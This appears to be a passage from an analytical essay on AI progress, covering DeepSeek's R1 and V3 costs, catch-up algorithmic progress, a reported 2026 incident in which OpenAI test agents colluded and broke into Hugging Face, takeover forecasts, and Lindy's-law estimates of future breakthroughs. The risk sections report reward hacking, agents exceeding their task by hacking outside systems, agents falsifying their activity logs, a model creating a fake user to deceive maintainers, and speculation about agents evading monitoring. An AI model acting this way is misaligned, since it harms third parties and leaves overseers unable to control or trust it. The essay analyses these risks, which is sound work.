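DeepSeek's first experiments, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, failed. The models wrote longer answers but repeated themselves, and their AIME scores hardly changed. The method started to work at 32 billion parameters.

The formula for comparing attempts suggests why. If all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, there is no difference between them to learn from. The chance that at least one is right is

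1 − (1 − p)^16

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With p at 15.6%, the base model's average on AIME, the model gets something to learn from 93% of the time. With p at 1% this falls to 15%, and with p at 0.1% to 1.6%. A weak model therefore spends nearly all its training on questions that teach it nothing, which supports Forethought's suspicion that this technique depends on scale.

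Increasing a model's size is only one way to raise p. DeepSeek also tried the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model pretrained on a lot of mathematics, and it worked. Distillation from R1 worked even better. The table gives scores on AIME 2024.

| Model | Parameters | Further training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Not published | No reasoning training | 9.3% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 7 billion | Alibaba's ordinary training | 7.9% |
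| Qwen2-Math-7B | 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (R1-Zero) | 671 billion | Reinforcement learning | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5 billion | Distillation from R1 | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 billion | Distillation from R1 | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | Distillation from R1 | 72.6% |

The two rows for Qwen2.5-32B are the most informative because they start from the same model. More than 10,000 rounds of reinforcement learning took it to 47.0%, while copying R1's answers took it to 72.6%. The copying also took little compute. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of about 5,400 tokens each and went through them two or three times. Three passes come to about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens). Ten H100s could do that in three days at full speed.

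A small group could therefore have a good reasoning model almost immediately, if someone with a large model had already made and released one.

### Four months from o1 to R1

R1 matched the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024, on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. It scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, slightly behind o1's 75.7%. Alibaba had also released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had released theirs by the end of March 2025.

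DeepSeek published the parameters of R1, R1-Zero and six distilled models under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. The paper gave the settings for the training runs and described what had failed. DeepSeek did not release everything needed to repeat the work exactly, but the paper showed that a simple reward for correct answers was enough, which was what other laboratories most needed to know.

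One explanation for the speed is that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, and there is some evidence for this. Guo and colleagues admit that the web pages in V3's pretraining text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. They say they did not add any such answers on purpose.

But this can't explain much of the reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's full chain of reasoning from users, so there was little of it to copy. DeepSeek says that V3-Base's training text ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B, the model used in the other experiment, in August, so its training data couldn't have included o1's output either. Reinforcement learning still gave it an AIME score nearly three times as high as that of Alibaba's own version. DeepSeek is describing its own work, and outsiders can't inspect the data,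 but they can run the method and have built on it since.

It seems more likely that several laboratories were already close to the method. DeepSeek had its training algorithm in February 2024, researchers widely knew the papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and o1 then showed that the approach was worth a large training run. This resembles the cases Robert Merton collected of scientists independently making the same discovery. Distillation is a much better explanation for the next stage, when models small enough to run on a laptop acquired the ability from R1.

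The reasoning stage was also cheap. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3-Base on 512 H800 chips in 198 hours, or about eight days. Excluding preparatory experiments, making R1 took 147,000 chip-hours altogether, which cost $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That was about 5% of what DeepSeek had already spent on training V3.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

R1 was cheap to train because DeepSeek already had V3, whose own low cost surprised many people. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's full training at 2.788 million H800-hours, or $5.6 million. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had come out five months earlier and did no better on most tests, took 30.84 million H100-hours, according to Meta's figures, reproduced on Microsoft's page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips to comply with American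 export controls.

We can work out where the elevenfold difference came from. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Llama uses all 405 billion and learned from 15.6 trillion. So the training compute was about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama

which is a ratio of 11.5. In pretraining each chip did about 1.2 × 10^18 operations an hour for both companies. DeepSeek's less precise 8-bit arithmetic should have made its chips faster, but any advantage seems to have gone into making up for slower links and the extra work of routing tokens to experts. Nearly all of the saving came from mixture of experts, a technique whose value grows with scale. Henry Josephson drew the same conclusion for Epoch AI, that the most important of DeepSeek's innovations work best in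 large models.

The comparison has several limits. Both figures cover only the final run, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* expressly leaves out earlier research and experiments. Meta had decided against mixture of experts, as Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, notes, so DeepSeek was beating a company that had chosen not to use a known technique. V3 also had help from another model, because DeepSeek distilled an early member of the R1 series into it after pretraining. (R1 itself started from V3-Base, which came before that step.)

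*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the first version of Foley and colleagues' study, mentions that some people doubted the figures altogether. The arithmetic above makes them believable for the final run, since DeepSeek's chips would only have needed to work as fast as Meta's, but it can't show how many other runs there were. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem but the ban on advanced chips was, which suggests its engineers would have used more compute if they could have got it.

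### Catching up is easier than leading

DeepSeek's progress was mostly what Aaron Scher calls *catch-up progress*, a fall in the compute needed to reach a level of capability that some model has already reached. *Frontier progress* is the increase, due to better methods, in the best capability that anyone can get from a given amount of compute. Unlike the leader, followers can distil a leading model, read the papers behind it, and skip the experiments needed to find out whether a result is possible.

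Catch-up is also easier to measure. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher chose a series of scores on a combined test and drew a separate trend line for each. The median was the 16-fold a year mentioned earlier, but the trends ranged from 2-fold at one score to 30,000-fold at another. An average that gave more weight to the scores with more data was nearly 60-fold.

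A critic in the comments objected that the result depended on models like Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The critic argued that anyone could improve on those models quickly, but that catching up with OpenAI or Anthropic would take longer. When Scher removed both models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median did not change. The critic withdrew the claim that those models drove the result, but still distrusted the method because its results were so scattered. The two disagreed less than it had seemed. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20-fold saving and the critic about 13-fold.

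Reasoning models raise a more basic problem with these figures, because Scher lets each model reason for as long as it can but counts only the compute used in training. As a check, he compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that training became roughly 40 times more efficient per year. But it also wrote so many more tokens that it cost more to run. Some of the apparent saving on training is therefore passed on to users as a higher running cost.

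At Scher's rate of 20-fold a year, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall a thousandfold in 2.3 years. Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, even without any training by the user. The 20-fold rate is relevant to forecasting when a dangerous capability will become common. Forecasts of when it will first appear should instead use the rate at which the leading companies' own methods improve, which is slower.

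### What the method did to risk

Reinforcement learning helps most where a program can check the result, and that includes some dangerous work, such as breaking into computer systems. R1's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, was 2,029, compared with 1,134 for V3. The improvement was smaller for fixing bugs in real software, where R1 solved 49% of problems and V3 solved 42%, but DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because they take so long to check. The cost of thinking time offers little protection against attacks. Scher cites a paper in which language models produced working exploits for about $24 each.

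Answers in biology are harder to check, though multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. DeepSeek's training set included 22,000 science questions, nearly a third of them in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These were reasoning models, but they also had better data and tools than their predecessors, so it isn't possible to say how much of the danger came from the new training method.

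The method also gave governments less warning of new capabilities. A government that tested V3-Base when it was released in December 2024 would have found that it solved 15.6% of AIME problems. Anyone with $200,000 and knowledge of the method could have raised that to 77.9% in about a week. Compute thresholds would not have covered V3 or the reasoning model built on it. Training V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and the reasoning stage added very little.

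R1 was easier to misuse than V3. When Guo and colleagues tested both with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's training, V3 gave unsafe answers 36% of the time and R1 86%. Guo and colleagues warn that a reasoning model can also make a dangerous plan more practical. However, reasoning does not have to make a model easier to misuse. OpenAI's o1 gave unsafe answers only 12% of the time, mostly because it refused to answer. DeepSeek's own service runs a filter that cuts R1's rate of unsafe answers to 4%, but people who download the model don't have to use the filter.

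Another danger is that a model learns to satisfy the checker without doing the task. DeepSeek saw this when it used a second model to judge R1's helpfulness. The reward kept rising while R1's programming got worse, so the company used that judge only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 rounds. Models can also fool a program that assigns rewards, though this is harder. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3, asked to make a program run faster, had in some cases altered the timer instead. The next section describes a far more serious incident in July 2026, which resulted from agents' focus on how they were being scored.

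But reasoning models also gave safety researchers something new, a written record of how a model reached its answer. Researchers at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a monitor given a model's reasoning detected cheating on programming tasks far more often than one that was given only the model's actions. The record is incomplete, though. When Anthropic's researchers put hints into questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time.

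The written record of a model's reasoning is also easy to spoil. When the OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating, it went on cheating and often stopped writing about it. Keeping the reasoning readable can also reduce performance, even when the model isn't cheating. Rewarding only the answer had led DeepSeek's R1-Zero to mix English and Chinese, but a reward for keeping to one language made a test model slightly worse at programming. A company under pressure from competitors might not accept that loss. Researchers have also published ways for a model to do its extra thinking inside the network without writing any words. If those turned out to work better, developers who adopted them would lose the record altogether.

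## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in: danger from methods already in use

By 2026, companies were using reinforcement learning to train *agents*, models that work on their own for hours or days with tools such as a command line. In July of that year, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, they broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. The break-in is the strongest recent evidence for the view that existing methods, scaled up, are dangerous enough, because every leading company already builds this kind of system.

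### Twelve hundred agents and one scoring program

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness that it has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone.

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt then spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but went ahead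 anyway. Some refused, and a few tried to stop the others.

Judging by that written reasoning, the agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check whether they had used the intended weakness. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that program, rather than to find answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes.

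Very hard or impossible tasks seem to have triggered much of this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from having access to one server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the network in under 13 hours. Agents also gained control of some of OpenAI's own research computers, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the affected credentials, brought in forensic specialists and notified law enforcement.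 OpenAI locked away the model most responsible and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

The break-in was a serious crime by human standards, but its lasting damage seems to have been modest. It matters more as evidence of what such agents will do without being asked.

### What OpenAI has published about the training

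About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal OpenAI research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released publicly. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, so a jump in size doesn't explain the agents' behaviour. The company trained the research model "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration", among other things.

No public source attributes the behaviour to a new technique or rules one out. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the model to be persistent, or how much compute that took. It removed some training details from METR's report, and the investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose. So nobody outside the company can calculate a compute-equivalent gain for whatever made this model different.

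OpenAI's published findings suggest that the model's behavior came from ordinary reinforcement learning on flawed tasks. Its researchers reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that complex cheating had become more common as the run went on. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and earned a reward, so training strengthened the habit. Other tasks were accidentally impossible because they required files the agent couldn't download. Agents had also begun leaving each other messages during training in May, two months before the attack.

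The most likely candidate for a new technique is training models to share work with other agents, which OpenAI thinks led to the unauthorised messages. But OpenAI generally trains its frontier models this way and doesn't present the method as a recent discovery. More computation when the models ran also contributed, since agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

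Similar behaviour at other companies makes a secret OpenAI method a less likely cause. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These companies all use reinforcement learning, and its tendency to reward the wrong behaviour has been known for years. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a program that kept hitting the same targets for points in a boat-racing game and never finished the race.

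### When breaking a rule earns more reward

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that the break-in is what this kind of training should be expected to produce. Baum considers an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. A simple version of the condition under which training favours breaking the rule is

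s_break − q × P > s_obey

where s_break and s_obey are the chances of success with and without breaking the rule, q is the chance that the monitor catches a violation, and P is the size of the penalty if success is worth 1.

As an invented example, suppose that breaking the rule succeeds 30% of the time and that the penalty for getting caught is twice the reward for success. If an honest attempt succeeds 25% of the time, breaking the rule has the higher expected reward only when the monitor catches fewer than 2.5% of violations. If the task is impossible to do honestly, that threshold rises to 15%, so training on impossible tasks is more likely to teach a model to cheat. More training could also make a model less safe. A monitor that catches 20% of violations is enough to make cheating a losing choice on both tasks, but if the agent learns to avoid notice and the rate falls to 10%, cheating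 becomes the better choice on the impossible one.

Baum doubts that separate safety training would solve the problem, because a model could learn to follow the rules only in situations that resemble that training. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave the models the instructions and software it uses for customers. That is encouraging for customers, but it is also roughly what we would expect if Baum is right. Baum's argument is theoretical and did not involve examining OpenAI's training runs, but it fits well with OpenAI's finding that rewarded cheating increased during training. If Baum is right, scaling up current training methods adds to the danger by itself, and making models safer through more training may require a new method.

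### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the practice of training models on human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people who wanted to stop them would be powerless. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

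Christiano's reason is close to Baum's. Training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from wanting to help, and more capable models find more ways to get the score. His example, reported in Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), was a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent put malicious code on a public software site to complete its task. When the software's maintainers got in the way, it created a fake user to persuade them that the code was reasonable.

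In an interview the following week (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. These are one person's judgements, and no model or track record supports the exact figures.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was also shaken by the break-in. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she compares it with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit the tests for its own code. She thinks the break-in is "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" from that starting point. She expects that within another six months agents will be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company. From there they might tamper with the company's monitoring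 and recruit newer models. One reader replied that OpenAI had simply taken poor precautions and could have run the test on machines with no connection to anything else. Better isolation probably would have prevented this attack, but it would help less against agents that a company has already trusted with its own systems. Cotra's percentage is best read as an expression of alarm, since nobody knows how far away a takeover is.

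Christiano only partly supports the view that scaling drives more of the risk. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because better algorithms spread easily and could be stolen. His forecast also assumes that these algorithms keep improving at the present pace, so it supports the claim that serious danger can arise without a breakthrough, but not the stronger claim that it can arise without any new techniques.

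### How visible the danger is

Someone who shares Byrnes's fear of an undiscovered method could accept all of this and still worry more about that method. The Hugging Face attack came from a known company, OpenAI, which could shut the model down and study it. Outsiders could also read what the agents wrote while planning the attack. OpenAI has since found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. If a small, unknown group built a brain-like system, there might be no such records and nobody able to investigate.

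The reply is correct about the contrast, but the events of July make the present danger seem less visible than the reply suggests. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and the internet. On June 27, staff responding to another alert decided that the test could continue. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

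The agents were also hard to study. The investigators had so much material that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, and copies of that model had joined the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but couldn't rule it out. About 7% of the agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, apparently to fool the scoring program. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but Cotra points out that future agents could use the same skills against human reviewers. Models may also behave better when watched. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano says that systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator.

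The danger may spread beyond a few companies. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and it regards deliberate attacks by groups of agents as a credible near-term threat. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in had found previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and in a program that OpenAI used. People are also using AI to break into systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, mentions researchers who used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code. Christiano adds that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of their work on algorithms.

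### A near danger and a speculative one

The usual answer to Byrnes is that a danger people can already observe deserves more weight than one that depends on a method nobody has found. The timing supports this, since even the earliest date in Byrnes's forecast, 2030, falls after Christiano's three years. If people lose control of AI in 2028, a method that might have been discovered in 2035 no longer matters.

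The two dangers are closer in their estimated probabilities. Byrnes's guess implies about a 4.5% chance of discovery each year. Multiplying that by his 90% probability of doom gives a risk of roughly 4% a year, compared with Christiano's 10% or so for the coming year. Both figures are so rough that a factor of two and a half is a small difference. Byrnes could fairly argue that an extra researcher might do more good working on the neglected possibility, since most people in AI safety already concentrate on LLMs. That would affect how to divide up the work, but it wouldn't make the speculative danger larger. For the next few years, there is better evidence for the danger from current systems, because people have seen these systems do harm.

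### Whether the recipe counts as old

Whether the break-in counts as a danger from existing methods depends on the date after which a method is considered new. The main methods behind it were only two to nine years old in 2026. The Transformer dates from 2017, step-by-step prompting from 2022, and the first released reasoning models from September 2024. If only methods introduced since the start of 2025 are new, scaling was mostly responsible for the break-in, unless OpenAI's unpublished training turns out to include something new. If the cutoff is early 2024, reasoning training also counts as a new method and was partly responsible.

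OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, 22 months before the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who argued that summer that language models were already dangerous enough, and that nobody needed to worry about new training methods, would have missed the danger from the method behind o1-preview. A person who feared new methods would have been right to expect trouble from one, though this one came from a leading company, built on a large pretrained model, and grew more dangerous as companies put more compute into it.

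## A forecast from past breakthroughs: how often they come

If techniques as important as reasoning training turn up every few years, a forecast based only on today's methods will soon be out of date. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander argues that even if LLMs are a dead end, the timing of past breakthroughs suggests a fair chance of a replacement within three to five years. He is responding to people who think AGI needs a new paradigm and conclude that it must be a long way off.

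### Lindy's law

Alexander treats AI methods as a family tree and lists the landmarks on the branch that leads to today's LLMs, from the neural networks of the 1950s to chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. AGI will share some of these ancestors, so the important question is how far back its branch splits off. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is a neural network, and probably deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. LeCun expects the first AGI to come from deep learning but not from LLMs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of LLMs, expects deep learning combined with something else. The missing breakthrough might then be about as big as the Transformer or, at worst, deep learning.

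To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will last about as long again. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after Lindy's, a New York deli, because of an anecdote about predicting comedians' careers. If a state of affairs has lasted a years, then

chance that it lasts at least t more years = a / (a + t)

The chance that it ends within t years is therefore t / (a + t), which is 50% when t equals a and 25% when t equals a/3. The table applies this formula to the five landmarks from 1967 onwards, though Alexander works out only the figures for deep learning and the Transformer.

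| Landmark | Year | Median wait for another as large | 25% chance within | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with several layers | 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 5% |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16% |
| Transformer and LLM | 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 25% |
| Training on human feedback, chatbots | 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 43% |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 60% |

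Alexander points out that people who expect LLMs to reach AGI think it will take about three to five years. So someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end should still give a 25% chance that the next paradigm will arrive within about the same time.

The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance as large as the Transformer takes more than 27 years, and a 25% chance that the next one as large as deep learning takes more than 48. Alexander needs only the probability of a short wait, because he is arguing against people who dismiss the risk. Anyone who wants a best guess has to take the long waits just as seriously.

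The formula looks arbitrary, but Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that it follows from a simple assumption. Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate k, so that the chance of waiting more than t years is e^(−kt). With a known k, the time already spent waiting makes no difference. But nobody knows k, so Ord treats every value between 0 and some maximum K as equally likely and averages over them:

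chance of a wait longer than t = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt) ≈ 1 / (Kt)

Dividing the result for a + t years by the result for a years gives a / (a + t). This holds even if the field isn't slowing down, because each year without a breakthrough is more evidence that k is small. The effect fades if k can't be close to zero, so Lindy's law doesn't suit someone who is sure that AI research will always produce a breakthrough every decade or so.

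### Counting landmarks instead

Lindy's law uses only the date of the last breakthrough and ignores how many came before it. The obvious alternative is to count them. Three of Alexander's landmarks fall in the 16 years after 2010, a rate of 3/16 a year. If that rate is constant, the chance of at least one more within three years is

1 − e^(−3 × 3/16) ≈ 43%

Three events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The standard 90% confidence interval runs from 14% to 77%.

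Ord's assumption also covers this case. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, and n breakthroughs have arrived in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is (T / (T + t))^(n+1). Lindy's law is the special case where n is 0 and T is measured from the last breakthrough. For three landmarks in 16 years, the chance of another within three years is 50%. This is a little higher than the 43% given by a fixed rate of 3/16 per year, because the true rate might be well above that.

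The choice of landmarks makes much more difference than the choice of formula.

| Landmarks counted | Period | Chance within three years, constant rate | Chance within three years, unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning and the Transformer | Since 1967 | 10% | 14% |
| The Transformer only | Since 2010 | 17% | 29% |
| Alexander's last four | Since 1967 | 18% | 22% |
| Alexander's last three | Since 2010 | 43% | 50% |
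| Those three, the Chinchilla rule and mixture of experts | Since 2010 | 61% | 64% |

Alexander's list arguably omits several breakthroughs. It has nothing between 1967 and 2010, though backpropagation, which still trains nearly every neural network, came into wide use in the 1980s, and the LSTM dates from 1997. It also covers only the techniques that led to chatbots, so it leaves out game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which might lead to a different line of AI systems. Finally, it can't include discoveries whose importance nobody has noticed yet. The Transformer was introduced in 2017 as a better translation program, and if somebody published its equivalent last year, nobody would know to count it. This is a reason to think the true wait between breakthroughs is shorter than the list implies.

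Others would remove entries. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2025 talk, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, that all the progress of the previous 10 to 15 years had come from small and medium improvements. She includes the Transformer, which she considers a big improvement on the LSTM but not a change of paradigm. That fairly describes how it looked at the time, but Gundlach estimates that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew from 77-fold to 352-fold in six years, so an improvement that seems medium-sized at first can turn out to be very large.

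*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) draws the line differently, between "evolutions" of the current paradigm and true shifts. It was written by a Google DeepMind team that includes Marcus Hutter and the company's co-founder Shane Legg. Large research communities are already working on evolutions, which include longer working memory and models that keep learning after release. A true shift would be a completely new architecture or way of training, perhaps on hardware that imitates neurons. The team considers such shifts "near impossible" to predict. Alexander's landmarks of 2022 and 2024 look like evolutions by this definition, which would make deep learning the clearest shift in 50 years and give a median wait of 16 years.

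Byrnes's guess of 5 to 25 years for a brain-like method implies almost exactly the same wait. The agreement is only weak evidence for either number, since Byrnes was guessing and Lindy's law uses almost no information about AI. But it shows that his forecast isn't wildly inconsistent with the record of past breakthroughs.

A large breakthrough may also not be the one that AGI needs. If half of all landmarks are the wrong kind, the constant-rate figure of 43% falls to 25%. If AGI needs two more landmarks, it falls to 11%. Alexander's 25% has the same problem, because it is the chance of an advance as exciting as the LLM, and that advance might be in robotics or protein design. So his argument succeeds against someone who thinks a new paradigm is safely decades away, but by his own reasoning, the chance of AGI from a new paradigm within three years is below 25%.

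### Most breakthroughs are not jumps

Frequent breakthroughs are dangerous mainly if they make capability jump. We have better evidence about jumps than about breakthroughs, because people have kept records of performance for centuries. The research group AI Impacts looked for cases where a technology suddenly got far ahead of its trend, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier pace. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

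AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events clearly produced a jump of more than a hundred years in some trend, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the nuclear bomb, which released about 4,500 times as much energy for its weight as TNT. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these rates are closer to an upper bound. Even with this selection, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the frequency of clear hundred-year jumps at only about 0.1% per trend per year.

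Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of even ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) analyzed 1,552 record scores on 435 AI tests. Its fitted model implies that at most about one improvement in 50 is more than ten times the typical size. The data ends in November 2021, before chatbots and reasoning models.

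This is evidence against a sudden leap, but measuring jumps in years of progress makes it look stronger than it is. Training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year, so a technique would need a compute-equivalent gain of 5^10, or almost 10 million, to put AI ten years ahead of scaling alone. Reasoning training put AI only about 17 months ahead, too little for AI Impacts to count. Because AI moves so quickly, a two-year jump could matter as much as a jump of several decades in bridge building.

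Grace also describes how some of the jumps happened, which bears on the argument between Byrnes and Greenblatt. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they managed it in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Byrnes expects a similar jump from a method that does nothing better than LLMs until it is almost finished. But anyone following both the speed and range of aeroplanes could have seen the 1919 jump coming, and Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect such breaks instead of only extending trends. For AI, that would mean tracking how quickly rival methods improve while they are still worse than LLMs.

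Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of growth. That rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance rose by 0.4 degrees a year before a new class of ceramics was discovered in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace calls this link a quick observation that needs checking, but reasoning models followed the same pattern, with a jump and then faster growth.

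### More researchers, harder problems

Alexander expects breakthroughs to come faster than Lindy's law predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will soon be doing research too. The gaps between breakthroughs on his list shrink from 43 years to 7, 5 and 2. This may be partly because recent advances seem more important than old ones.

The main reason to expect the opposite is that ideas get harder to find. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping up the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

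Alexander replies that fields usually add enough researchers to compensate, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. Neither effect seems to matter much in the short run. If AI breakthroughs get harder at the same 7% a year, doubling the number of researchers every five years raises the 43% chance of a landmark within three years to 47%, while keeping the number constant lowers it to 40%. The difference would be large over 20 years, but over three it is tiny compared with the effect of adding or removing a landmark.

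It's also unclear whether Bloom's result applies to new paradigms. Much of it concerns steady improvement along an existing line of research, where researchers take the easy ideas first. A new paradigm starts a new line with its own easy ideas, and there are too few cases to tell whether new paradigms get harder to find.

Investors now fund more of the search for new techniques. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which announced just over $1 billion in funding in March 2026. The company is building "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will change instead of which word comes next. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, has founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn mainly from their own trial and error, with little human text. Such systems are close to the kind of AI that worries Byrnes.

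Such companies raise the chance of discovery most if they try different things, since groups that all face the same obstacle add little to each other's chances. They also look quite different from the small groups in Byrnes's scenario, because each could find a method that needs a lot of compute and scale it up on its own. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, $1 billion rents 500 million chip-hours, about 180 times what DeepSeek-V3's training took.

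### Will companies switch only when scaling stalls?

The date of the next paradigm is less important if Alexander is right about why new paradigms have mattered. He argues that they let scaling continue after an old method stopped turning compute into results. LLMs still turn compute into results, so he thinks the leading companies won't risk a switch. If LLMs stall, he predicts a few months of confusion while the companies try proposals they already have, after which progress will resume from the same point at the same rate. He concludes that the best forecast is to extend the current trend, whether or not LLMs can reach AGI.

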